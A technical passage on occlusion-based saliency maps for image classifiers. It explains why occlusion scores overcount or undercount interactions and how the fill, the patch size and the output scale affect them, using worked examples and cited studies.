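Interactions can be present even when the gap is zero, because positive and negative ones can cancel. Suppose a model adds the output of an AND of features 1 and 2 to the output of an OR of features 3 and 4. The model outputs 2 on the full image and 0 on the baseline. The occlusion scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 2. But features 1 and 2 together contribute only 1, and features 3 and 4 contribute the other 1 despite scoring 0.

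### Double counting or omission

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) found that Occlusion-1 leaves interactions out, whereas the same group's 2023 analysis found that it counts them repeatedly. These findings seem to contradict each other, but they differ because the analyses start from different points. The 2020 analysis expands the model around the image and treats hiding a feature as the change, while the 2023 analysis expands it around the baseline and treats revealing a feature as the change.

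In the AND model, adding either feature alone to the baseline has no effect, but adding both raises the output by 1. Occlusion counts this interaction twice, once in each feature's score. Starting from the full image instead, hiding either feature lowers the output by 1, but hiding both also lowers it by 1 rather than 2, because hiding one already removes the whole output. The interaction is now this correction of 1, which occlusion misses because it never hides two features at once. The interaction is defined differently from each starting point, but both calculations give the same scores and the same gap of -1.

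### When the scores sum to too much or too little

Calculating every interaction in an image is impractical, since even 20 patches have more than a million subsets. The direction of the mismatch nevertheless follows from a simpler condition. A model is supermodular on an image if revealing a feature never raises the output by less when more of the other features are already visible:

u(S ∪ {i}) - u(S) ≤ u(T ∪ {i}) - u(T) whenever S is contained in T and i is in neither.

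In a supermodular model, such as the AND model, the features always reinforce one another. If the inequality is always reversed, the model is submodular and the features substitute for one another, as in the OR model.

To see how this fixes the direction, start with the baseline and reveal the features one at a time, in any order. The increases in output must add up to f(x) - f(b), because every intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Each increase measures a feature's effect when only the earlier features are visible. The feature's occlusion score measures its effect when all the others are visible. If the model is supermodular, the occlusion score is at least as large as the increase, for every feature. Adding up over all the features gives

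a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n ≥ f(x) - f(b).

For a submodular model, the same steps with the inequality reversed show that the scores sum to at most the output difference.

Adding each feature alone to an empty image has the opposite problem. Covert and colleagues describe methods of this kind, which score a feature by u({i}) - u(∅). For a supermodular model, these scores sum to at most the output difference. In the study room, the book scores 3 and the desk and lamp score 0, so the scores sum to 3, while the true difference is 5 and occlusion's scores sum to 9. The order reverses in the OR model, where adding features gives a sum of 2, the true difference is 1, and occlusion gives a sum of 0. If both sums are strictly above the output difference, or both are strictly below it, the features reinforce one another in some combinations and substitute for one another in others.

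A positive gap or a negative one can arise even if the classifier combines its evidence by simple addition. Suppose that a classifier has two classes and that each of two patches adds 4 to its logit. On the logit, the patches score 4 each and the scores sum correctly to 8. The probabilities behave differently, and the result depends on the logit of the baseline:

| Baseline logit | Probability with neither patch | With one patch | With both | Each occlusion score | Sum of scores | Output difference |
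|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -8 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.482 | 0.964 | 0.4997 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.4997 |

With a baseline logit of -8, one patch is far too little to make the class probable, so the pair behaves like an AND and the scores sum to almost twice the output difference. With a baseline logit of 0, one patch is nearly enough, so the pair behaves like an OR and the scores sum to only 7% of the difference. The patches and their effects on the logit are the same in both cases. The interactions come from the S-shaped function that turns the logit into a probability.

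### Patches

The same reasoning applies when occlusion hides whole patches. According to Theorem 4 of Deng and colleagues, the score of a patch is the sum of the single effects of all its pixels and of every interaction that involves at least one of them. If the patches cover the image without overlapping, and m(S) is the number of patches that contain pixels from S, then

gap = -(sum over all non-empty sets of pixels S of (m(S) - 1) · J(S)).

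An interaction now counts once for each patch it touches rather than once for each pixel. If all of its pixels lie in one patch, it counts once and adds nothing to the gap. Larger patches contain more of these whole interactions. In the study room, a single patch over the desk and lamp scores 2 and the book still scores 5, so the sum falls from 9 to 7. A patch over all three objects scores 5, which equals the output difference. A patch that covers both eyes of a dog can also measure an effect that does not appear in the scores of two separate patches.

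However, larger patches do not always bring the sum closer to the output difference. In the model that adds an AND to an OR, the four separate scores happen to sum to the correct total, 2. If one patch covers features 1 and 2, it scores 1, features 3 and 4 still score 0, and the sum drops to 1. The separate scores counted the positive interaction between features 1 and 2 twice, which offset the error from the negative interaction between features 3 and 4. The patch counts the positive interaction only once, so the error is no longer offset. A larger patch also always gives less information about where the evidence is, and a patch the size of the image gives an exact sum but no information about location.

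Overlapping patches also cause overcounting, independently of interactions. With the patch size and steps that Petsiuk and colleagues used for occlusion, each pixel away from the borders lies in 64 patches, so adding up all the patch scores counts it 64 times, even for a linear model.

Copying a patch's score to all its pixels also inflates the total. If hiding a patch of 16 by 16 pixels lowers a probability by 0.3, each of its 256 pixels scores 0.3, and the scores sum to 76.8, even though a probability can't fall by more than 1. Averaging over overlapping windows has the same effect. With the 100-pixel windows of Zintgraf and colleagues, the pixel scores for a linear model sum to about 100 times the output difference, apart from effects at the borders.

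Dividing a patch's score by its number of pixels solves this problem, since 256 pixels with 0.0012 each sum to 0.3 again. But it assumes that all the pixels contributed equally, and it does not fix the double counting between patches. Deng and colleagues also object that copying gives pixels credit for interactions they play no part in. A pixel of plain background receives the same score as a pixel of the eye if both lie in the same patch.

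### What other perturbation maps sum to

Most other perturbation methods also produce maps with the wrong total, but for different reasons. The study-room model, whose output difference is 5, allows an exact comparison.

| Map | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| RISE, each object visible half the time | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| LIME, all masked copies weighted equally | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
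| Best mask of one object | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A RISE score is an average output, so it includes any output that the model would produce anyway. Adding a constant of 10 to the study-room model raises each RISE score by 10 and the sum from 7.5 to 37.5, while the output difference is still 5. In the extreme case, a classifier returns 0.8 for every image, and its exact RISE map is 0.8 everywhere. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the scores sum to about 40,141, although the output difference is zero. This failure does not require interactions, so it occurs with linear models too.

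Converting the scores into average effects of revealing a feature, as in the two-pixel example, removes the constant. Game theorists call this average effect the Banzhaf value, which Covert and colleagues trace to a measure of power in voting. In the study room, the Banzhaf values are 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their sum, 4.5, falls short because revealing the desk has an effect only if the lamp and the book are both visible, which happens a quarter of the time. In general, each member of S receives J(S) / 2^(|S| - 1). The members of a pair therefore receive all of its interaction between them, while a set of three receives three quarters and a set of ten only 2%. The corrected RISE map thus gives large interactions almost no weight, whereas occlusion counts them too often.

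The Banzhaf value does have a weaker kind of additivity, which Covert and colleagues list as 2-efficiency. If two features merge into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of their separate values. Revealing the desk and lamp together raises the output by 2 if the book is visible and by 0 if it isn't, so the merged feature's value is the average, 1, which equals the sum of the separate values, 0.5 + 0.5. This guarantee covers merging two features at a time, but not the sum over the whole image.

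LIME's coefficients need not sum to the output difference because a linear model usually cannot match all the masked copies. If g is the fitted model, its coefficients sum to its prediction for the full image minus its prediction for the baseline. The gap is therefore the difference between two errors:

gap = (f(x) - g(full image)) - (f(b) - g(baseline)).

An equally weighted fit to the study room predicts 4 for the full room and -0.5, its constant, for the empty one. The errors are 1 and 0.5, so the gap is their difference, 0.5. LIME's usual weights and its selection of superpixels would change these numbers.

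Covert and colleagues showed that occlusion is a special case of such a fit. If only the full image and the copies with one feature hidden have any weight, the best coefficients are the occlusion scores, and the constant is f(x) minus their sum. In the study room, that constant is 5 - 9 = -4. The linear model matches all four outputs that occlusion measures, but it predicts -4 for an empty room, whose true output is 0. The completeness gap is therefore also the error from extrapolating from an image with one part missing to an image with every part missing. The scores from an additive fit sum correctly if the fit has to match the model exactly on both the full image and the baseline. Covert and colleagues express this requirement as an infinite weight on those two inputs.

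The values of a mask optimised for a fixed area sum to that area, which the user chooses. If the mask must preserve 10% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, its values sum to about 5,018, whether the classifier is certain of the class or gives it almost no probability. Fong and colleagues tried six areas, so the total can take only six values in their setup. It measures how much of the image the classifier needs rather than how much output the image produces.

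Prediction difference analysis double counts interactions, as occlusion does. In Theorem 5, Deng and colleagues describe it as occlusion averaged over many baselines, with each member of an interaction still receiving the full interaction. They analyse a plain difference in output, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues score changes in log-odds. The method also draws new fillings for each window, so in practice there is no single baseline image whose output could be used as f(b).

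The squared scores that Greydanus and colleagues compute for game-playing agents do not add up even if every effect is additive. If blurring either of two spots lowers the same logit by 2 and affects nothing else, each spot scores ½ · 2² = 2. Blurring both lowers the logit by 4 and gives a score of ½ · 4² = 8, twice the sum of the separate scores.

### Overdetermination

The zero scores in the OR model are a version of an old problem in theories of causation, called overdetermination. An effect is overdetermined if it has several causes and each would have been enough without the others. Under the simplest counterfactual test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so none of these causes passes. Occlusion applies this test to one feature at a time, which is why the features in the OR model score zero.

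Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the simple test does not count her throw as a cause. Chockler and Halpern use a more permissive definition, on which Suzy's throw is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, such as Billy not throwing. The degree of responsibility is then

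1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause. In the simplest model of the story, the bottle shatters if either child throws, which is an OR. One change is enough to make Suzy's throw decisive, so her degree of responsibility is ½, as is Billy's. Under an AND, each cause is decisive already and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Chockler and Halpern also give a more detailed model in which Suzy's rock arrives first. Her responsibility rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. The simple OR is the closer analogy for most image classifiers, since the network receives the whole image at once, including both of a dog's eyes.

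Their main example, a vote among 11 people, combines both patterns. Let the output be 1 if candidate B wins and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline replace a vote for B with a vote for the opponent. If B wins 11 to 0, changing one vote makes no difference, so all the occlusion scores are 0. If B wins 6 to 5, changing any one of the six votes for B changes the result, so each of those votes scores 1 and the scores sum to 6. The output difference is 1 in both cases. Each voter in the first election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's choice could matter. Each of B's supporters in the second election has a degree of responsibility of 1.

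Responsibility therefore solves the problem of zero scores, but its scores still do not add up correctly. They sum to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a later treatment of the same idea, notes that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all", although it lies between 0 and 1. The paper also calls the formula naive and suggests 1/2^k instead, which would give each voter in the unanimous election a score of 1/32.

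*Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) applies these ideas to images and scores each pixel 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest set of other pixels that makes that pixel decisive. Two interchangeable features then score ½ each, whereas occlusion would give them 0. The explanation tool ReX uses a different rule, described in *You Only Explain Once* (2023). A part that is sufficient for the classification by itself gets a responsibility of 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each gets 1/5. Under this rule, the two features of an OR get 1 each and those of an AND get ½ each, the reverse of Chockler and Halpern's values.

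*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) connects the two rules by showing that the ReX version is a degree of responsibility calculated for the fully masked image. There, k is the number of other parts one would have to uncover, rather than hide, before uncovering a given part changes the classification. If either of two features is enough for the classification, the classification is missing only while both are hidden, so an OR in the full image becomes an AND in the masked one.

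ReX ranks the pixels by responsibility and collects them from the top of the ranking until they are sufficient for the original classification, so its scores do not need to sum to any particular value. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX in this way on medical images.

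## How large is the mismatch in real image classifiers, and what changes it?

The completeness gap of an occlusion map takes little computation to measure, but Ancona and colleagues and the later groups described here measured related quantities, such as how well summed scores track the effect of removing several features, or how much of an image a classifier can lose. None of their figures compares the total of the occlusion scores with the output difference, so they do not give a typical size for the gap. They do show that the mismatch grows as more features are removed together, and that single occlusions undercount evidence that is duplicated in a photograph. The fill can change the scores more than any other setting.

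### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues began this line of measurement with Sensitivity-n. As a formula, it requires that, for every set S of n features,

sum of a_i over all i in S = f(x) - f(x with the features in S set to the baseline).

Sensitivity-1 requires each score to equal the drop in output from hiding that one feature, so Occlusion-1 satisfies it by definition. When n is the total number of features, the only possible set is the whole image, and Sensitivity-n becomes completeness, which DeepLIFT satisfies only on networks that do not multiply features together.

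Proposition 4 of the paper states that Occlusion-1 and the four gradient-based methods that agree with it on linear models satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

The proof rests on comparing n = 1 with n = 2. Sensitivity-1 fixes every score at its occlusion value. Sensitivity-2 then requires that hiding two features together lower the output by exactly the sum of the two separate drops, which fails if their effects depend on each other. This argument applies to any method that gives each feature a single number, regardless of how the method calculates it. The study-room model, for example, has three scores to choose but seven sets of objects that could be removed, and each set imposes its own equation.

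Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n on an image if the features have no interactions there, even if the model is not linear. For example, the model f = x1² + x2 is not linear, but at (3, 1) with a baseline of zero its occlusion scores are 9 and 1, which correctly sum to 10. Linearity is necessary for the five methods to agree. In this example, multiplying each input by its gradient, one of the five methods, gives x1 a score of 18 rather than 9.

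### How the correlation falls

Real classifiers do have interactions, so Ancona and colleagues measured how far the methods fall short. For a given input and n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, set each to zero, and recorded the change in output. They calculated the correlation between these changes and the sums of those features' scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together along a straight line. They repeated this for values of n from one feature to about 80% of all features, and averaged the results over about 1,000 samples from each dataset.

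Ancona and colleagues tested networks of very different sizes. On MNIST, they used a fully connected network and a convolutional one, which slides small filters across the image, and tried each with four kinds of nonlinear step. They also tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and the much larger Inception V3 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two other networks classified film reviews as positive or negative.

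In every experiment, the correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as n grew, though on the simple models it remained fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues concluded that occlusion is better at identifying the few most important features, and recommended Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many features at once. The nearest exception was a very shallow network for film reviews, where all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. This suggests that each word affected the output independently of its context.

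Correlation is a lenient test of whether scores add up. If removing a set always lowered the output by half the summed scores, the correlation would be 1 even though the scores overcounted by a factor of two. Correlation cannot test completeness, because only one set contains every feature and a correlation needs several. The random sets also scatter pixels across the image, whereas someone adding up the scores in a lesion cares about a connected region, where neighbouring pixels may interact much more strongly than scattered ones.

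One handwritten zero from MNIST illustrates the fall in correlation. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but Occlusion-1 did not. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time, in the order of each method's ranking, and tracked the output. The output changed faster with Occlusion-1's ranking at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

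They suggest this happens because no single pixel in the middle of the digit matters much, but several together do. The baseline value, zero, is mid-grey in these rescaled images, so "removing" a background pixel inside the digit's hole turns it grey. Removing enough of them begins to fill the hole.

### Redundant evidence in photographs

Many photographs contain more evidence than a classifier needs. *One Explanation is Not Enough*, by Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), shows a goldfinch that the convolutional network VGG recognises with high confidence from any of three different parts of the picture. The consequence for occlusion is the OR pattern, in which a small patch is enough to classify the object, but removing that patch does not reduce the network's confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images where this happens.

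Shitole and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of VGG's original confidence when the rest of the image was hidden. For 80% of the images, ten or fewer of the 49 patches were enough.

A small sufficient region does not prove redundancy, since the rest of the picture might be empty background. Redundancy depends on whether an image has several such regions, and the published figures on this conflict. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, but they also report that 79% of images have one region, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four, which implies an average of about 1.2. Even by the second, more cautious set of figures, about 18% of images have at least two non-overlapping regions that are each sufficient.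 The proportion rises to about 31% if two regions may share one patch.

The true proportions could be higher, because the search covered only promising combinations and widening it turned up more regions. They could also be lower, because Shitole and colleagues hid the other patches with either zeros or a heavy blur, and a blur does not remove all the information in a patch.

If an image has two separate regions that are each enough to keep 90% of the original confidence, hiding any one patch leaves at least one of them intact. As long as revealing more of the image never lowers the confidence, no patch can then score more than 10% of the original confidence. If the two regions share a patch, only that patch can score higher, so the map would highlight it and little else, although most of the evidence lies elsewhere.

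Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people could predict such effects. They showed participants two partly hidden versions of an image and asked which one the network would classify more confidently. Participants were significantly more accurate with a graph of several sufficient regions than with a single saliency map.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet images into 196 patches and set randomly chosen patches to zero. With half the patches removed, a vision transformer called DeiT-S still ranked the correct class first for 70% of the images. With 80% removed, the best accuracy was about 60%. A larger version, DeiT-B, was still 37% accurate with 90% removed.

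The 70% figure implies that many images contain enough evidence to identify the class in each of two separate halves. If we hide a random half of the patches, the hidden half is also a random half, so the network should be right about 70% of the time with either one. Each half fails in about 30% of cases, so at least one fails in no more than about 60%, and each half is enough by itself in at least about 40%. This is indirect evidence about occlusion scores, because Naseer and colleagues measured accuracy, and a class's probability can fall a long way before another class overtakes it.

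*What Pixels Are Enough?*, by Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), finds that even less of the image can be enough if an optimiser chooses the pixels. When they kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings, the average probability of the target class was 74.2% for one transformer and 76.3% for another. This shows that a small region can be enough, but not that other regions of the same image would also be enough.

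Trędowicz and colleagues came closer to showing alternative sufficient sets when they compared the masks for a transformer with those for a convolutional network. The area shared by the two masks was only about 13% of their combined area, compared with about 60% for repeated runs on the same network. The two networks can therefore recognise the same object from largely different pixels, so the photograph contains more than one sufficient set, even if each network relies on only one.

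### Patch size and shape

Ancona and colleagues hid parts of a single photograph with grey squares of different sizes. The occlusion map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Ancona and colleagues did not measure the difference between the maps, but the example shows that an image's occlusion map depends on the chosen patch size.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) varied the patch size systematically, although not for an image classifier. The network it tested detects floods by labelling every pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. Schlegel and Hänsch covered parts of the image with squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide. Each square's score was the change in a class's predicted probability, averaged over the area of interest outside the square. The scores shrank as the squares became smaller.

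That result alone is not evidence of interactions, because a square 128 pixels wide has 256 times the area of one 8 pixels wide and would usually have a larger effect even in a linear model. To detect interactions, one must compare the large square's score with the sum of the scores of the 256 small squares inside it, averaging the change over the same area in both cases. Schlegel and Hänsch identify another problem with large squares. A square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its score cannot show whether the river or the banks mattered. Superpixels that follow the river's outline reduce this problem.

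Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They rated each map by hiding the pixels from least to most important, then from most to least important, and measuring the area between the two class-probability curves. A larger area means the map ranks the pixels better.

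The formula that turns outputs into scores made little difference. Four formulas, including those of LIME and RISE, had average ratings between 14.5% and 15.9% on a square grid with one score per segment. Keeping RISE's formula but replacing the grid with superpixels raised its rating from 15.9% to 18.0%. Blending the scores across superpixel borders then raised it to 18.8%.

Which segments were hidden together mattered more. Hiding one segment at a time, as occlusion does, scored 13.3% with every formula, while thousands of random combinations scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. Much of this improvement comes from the additional runs, but even 50 random combinations, about as many runs as occlusion needs, scored 16.0% with RISE's formula, though only 6.8% with LIME's.

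These results fit the idea that occlusion misses effects that appear only when several segments are hidden. However, they don't test the totals, because the rating depends only on how the scores rank the pixels, and doubling every score would leave it unchanged. Pihlgren and Främling also used a single fill colour for all the maps, so they found that segmentation matters more than the formula, but not how much the fill matters.

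### Changing the fill

Interactions depend on the baseline, so changing the fill can change all of them. It can also change f(b), and therefore the output difference that the scores are supposed to add up to.

Suppose a class has a probability of 0.9 and two patches contain all the evidence for it. Filling either patch with black might reduce the probability to 0.3, and filling both might reduce it to 0. Blurring leaves more of the original content, so it might reduce the probability only to 0.8 for either patch and 0.4 for both.

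| | Black fill | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with nothing hidden | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With either patch hidden | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| With both hidden | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each occlusion score | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sum of scores | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Output difference | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Interaction between the patches | 0.3 | -0.3 |
| Completeness gap | -0.3 | 0.3 |

Both columns use the same classifier and image. With one fill, the patches reinforce each other, so the scores overcount. With the other, they substitute for each other, so the scores undercount. Whether two parts of an image are redundant therefore depends partly on the fill.

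When a baseline is neutral, meaning its output is near zero, the output difference stays close to f(x). The outputs for partly hidden images can still depend on which neutral fill is used. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) tested this by running RISE on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with five fills: black, grey, white, the average colour of the training images, and a strong blur.

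The maps changed with the fill. In one photograph, the fill changed how many people the map highlighted, and in another it moved the highlight from a bird's left wing to its feet. These are four hand-picked examples, so they show that a neutral fill can change a map but not how often it does. Brunke and colleagues note that the weaker blurs in earlier work can leave the class with a probability well above zero. Such a blur isn't neutral, and it also shrinks the output difference.

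RISE uses random masks, so differences between fills are hard to separate from noise. Brunke and colleagues therefore made each map three times with independent masks, and compared fills only on images for which the three maps agreed. With the standard settings and 32,768 masks per map, four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues had used for this network, the maps agreed for only 389 of 1,000 images. Brunke and colleagues chose the threshold for agreement partly by eye, so this figure is a reason to be cautious about noise but not a reliable estimate of how often RISE fails.

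One of the failures was on a picture of several goldfish. When half the image is visible, at least one fish is almost always in view, so nearly every mask gives a high output and the differences RISE uses are small. Showing only 10% of the image at a time produced stable maps. Redundancy makes an occlusion map faint, but it can make a random-mask map noisy.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured the effect of the fill on the outputs directly. They hid superpixels in random order until none were left and averaged the probability of the originally predicted class along the way. This average summarises the outputs from which occlusion scores and interactions are calculated. They then compared how much it varied with each setting:

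| Setting | Typical variation in the average probability |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

The choice of fill had more than twice the effect of any other setting. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, kept the probability highest. Content from random training images left it lowest because, though natural, it adds evidence that conflicts with the rest of the picture.

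The effect of superpixel size also depends on how the removed regions are filled. Simple fills such as a constant colour preserved more of the probability when the superpixels were large, whereas inpainting preserved more when they were small. Many small constant patches create a conspicuous pattern, while small holes are easier to inpaint convincingly.

Blücher and colleagues treat a high average probability as a sign that a fill is reliable. This is reasonable if the alternative is a fill that disrupts the network's predictions, but a generator that redraws the hidden object would also keep the probability high. Every part of the object would then get a low occlusion score because the fill had restored the evidence.

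In the flood study, the fill itself could add evidence. Water appears dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the darkest value in the image makes land look like water to the network. With this fill, land generally scored higher than water in every type of scene. Schlegel and Hänsch then removed regions in order of their supposed importance, and the flood map remained fairly accurate until they reached the water. In some scenes that were mostly land, this happened only after they had removed 85 to 95% of the regions.

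Other fills produced different maps for the same network. Shuffling the pixels within each patch, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, mainly highlighted shorelines. When patches were filled with the average background value, water supported the prediction in some types of scene and counted against it in others. Each map shows the network's response to a particular alteration, and calling them all "removal" obscures how the alterations differ.

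### Inputs unlike the training images

Photographs with black squares in them are unlike the images most classifiers are trained on. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that the squares can determine the prediction. ResNet-50 classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they blacked out. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, blacking out random patches shifted the model's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this effect missingness bias.

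To check whether the lost content was responsible, Jain and colleagues also removed the least relevant patches first. The predictions still changed quickly. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

Missingness bias can inflate the sum of occlusion scores. Suppose a black square lowers a class's probability by 0.01 regardless of what it covers. That is hardly visible on a heatmap, but over a grid of 196 patches it adds 1.96 to the total, while the probability can't fall by more than 1. The effect levels off as the image fills with squares, but occlusion covers one patch at a time, so every score includes the full effect of the first square. Redundant evidence lowers the sum, so a total may be correct only because two large errors cancel.

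The bias also makes maps depend on the arbitrary choice of fill colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the patches it ranked most important for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these patches overlapped little more than randomly selected ones would, so a LIME map of this network depends almost as much on the fill colour as on the image.

How a network was trained makes a large difference. Naseer and colleagues found that ResNet-50 scored 0.1% with half the patches set to zero, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. But convolutional networks can use redundant evidence. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, and the one trained on heavily altered images still predicted the correct class confidently when much of the image was covered with a constant colour. Jain and colleagues likewise reduced the bias by retraining ResNet-50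 on images with half the patches blacked out, although the map then explains the retrained network rather than the original.

With a vision transformer, one can avoid using a fill by leaving out the tokens for the hidden patches and running the network on the rest. When Jain and colleagues did this, predictions remained stable even with large parts of the image missing, and those that did change usually moved to a related class. LIME's maps also no longer depended on a fill colour. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion inpainting affected a transformer's outputs in much the same way as leaving out tokens, so inpainting is a plausible substitute for networks that require a complete image.

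Leaving out tokens does not make the scores add up, because parts of an image can be redundant. If an image shows two goldfish, for example, the classifier can still recognize a goldfish when either one is removed.

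## Can scores from different images be compared?

We can compare the occlusion scores of individual patches across images if the classifier, patch size, fill and output scale are the same, because each score then measures the effect of the same kind of removal. Totals, percentages and regional sums are much less reliable, because occlusion counts some interactions too often and misses redundant evidence. The size of this error varies from image to image.

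### Three images with the same output

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for each of three images and 0 for the baseline. Each image has four patches. In image A, patch 1 alone determines the output. In image B, either patch 1 or patch 2 is enough for the full output. In image C, the output is 0.9 if patches 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 if any of them is missing. The other patches have no effect.

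| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score of patch 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Score of patch 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Score of patch 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Score of patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of scores | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Patch 1's share of the sum | 100% | undefined | 33% |
| Drop from hiding patches 1 and 2 together | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The evidence in each image raises the output by the same amount, from 0 to 0.9, but a user who compares totals would conclude that image C contains three times as much evidence as image A and that image B contains none. If the patches don't overlap, dividing the total by the number of patches gives the average drop in output from hiding one patch at random. This is 0.225 for A, 0 for B and 0.675 for C, so C is the easiest to disrupt by hiding a single patch and B is the hardest.

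Comparing shares of the total is misleading in a different way. Hiding patch 1 removes the entire output in both A and C, but its share is 100% in A and only 33% in C, because two other patches in C are also indispensable. In B, its share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Hiding patches 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 0.9 in every image. If these patches form the top half of each image, a user might add their scores to find out how much the top half matters, and would get 0.9 for A, 0 for B and 1.8 for C.

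Averaging the three maps gives 0.6 for patch 1, 0.3 each for patches 2 and 3, and 0 for patch 4. Each average is meaningful by itself. For example, hiding patch 1 lowers the output by 0.6 on average. But the averages add up to 1.2, while the average output difference is 0.9, so it would be wrong to say patch 1 supplies half of the evidence in this dataset. Comparing groups of images has the same problem. A group with equal numbers of A and B images has an average total of 0.45, while one with equal numbers of A and C images has an average total of 1.8, which is four times as large. Yet the classifier's output is 0.9 for every image in both groups.

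### Comparing single patches

Scores from two images can be compared if the removal method and the output scale are the same. A score of 0.3 then means that removing the patch lowers the output by 0.3 in either image. The score measures how much the output depends on the patch, given the rest of the image. Patch 1 scores 0.9 in A and 0 in B, so the classifier depends on it in A but not in B. This doesn't show that patch 1 contains less evidence in B. If we show the classifier only patch 1, the output is 0.9 for both A and B, and 0 for C. Comparing the evidence in a patch across images therefore requires at least this second measurement, which can rank the images differently from the first.

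Even with identical settings, removals in different images may not be equivalent. A 50-by-50-pixel patch might cover a whole bird in one photograph and only its eye in a close-up. A black fill changes a white object far more than a dark one. Equal scores therefore mean that covering equal areas had equal effects, which doesn't establish that the bird and the eye matter equally.

A probability can't fall below zero, so the original output limits how large a score can be. A drop of 0.3 removes a third of an output of 0.9 but all of an output of 0.3. If this matters for the comparison, one can divide each score by the output difference, f(x) - f(b), to get the fraction of that difference that disappears when the patch is hidden. For patch 1, this fraction is 100% in A, 0% in B and 100% in C. The fractions in a map need not sum to 100%, but they remain comparable between images because the divisor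 doesn't depend on the other scores in the map.

### Logits and probabilities across images

The choice between logits and probabilities can change which of two images has the higher score. Consider a two-class model with a single logit, and suppose that hiding a patch lowers the logit by 2 in each of two images:

| Original probability | Probability with the patch hidden | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|
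| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The two patches are equally important on the logit scale, but the second patch's score is seven times the first's on the probability scale. Equal drops in probability can also correspond to different drops in the logit. Lowering a probability by 0.3 requires a logit drop of 3.8 if it starts at 0.99, but only 1.25 if it starts at 0.60.

Drops in probability and drops in log-odds, the scores used in prediction difference analysis, can rank patches from different images in opposite orders. Within a single image, the two rankings always agree in a two-class model, because all the patches start from the same output and a larger drop in log-odds always produces a larger drop in probability. A user who has only ranked patches within one image may therefore not notice that the scale matters.

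Evidence for other classes also affects the probability. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that the logit for each colour equals the number of pixels of that colour. Suppose there are two classes, red and blue, and hiding a pixel replaces it with a background colour that the network ignores. In an image with five red pixels and one blue one, hiding a red pixel lowers the probability of "red" from 0.98 to 0.95. In an image with five red pixels and three blue ones, it lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The red logit falls by 1 in both images, but the probability falls five times as much in the second because that image has more evidence for blue.

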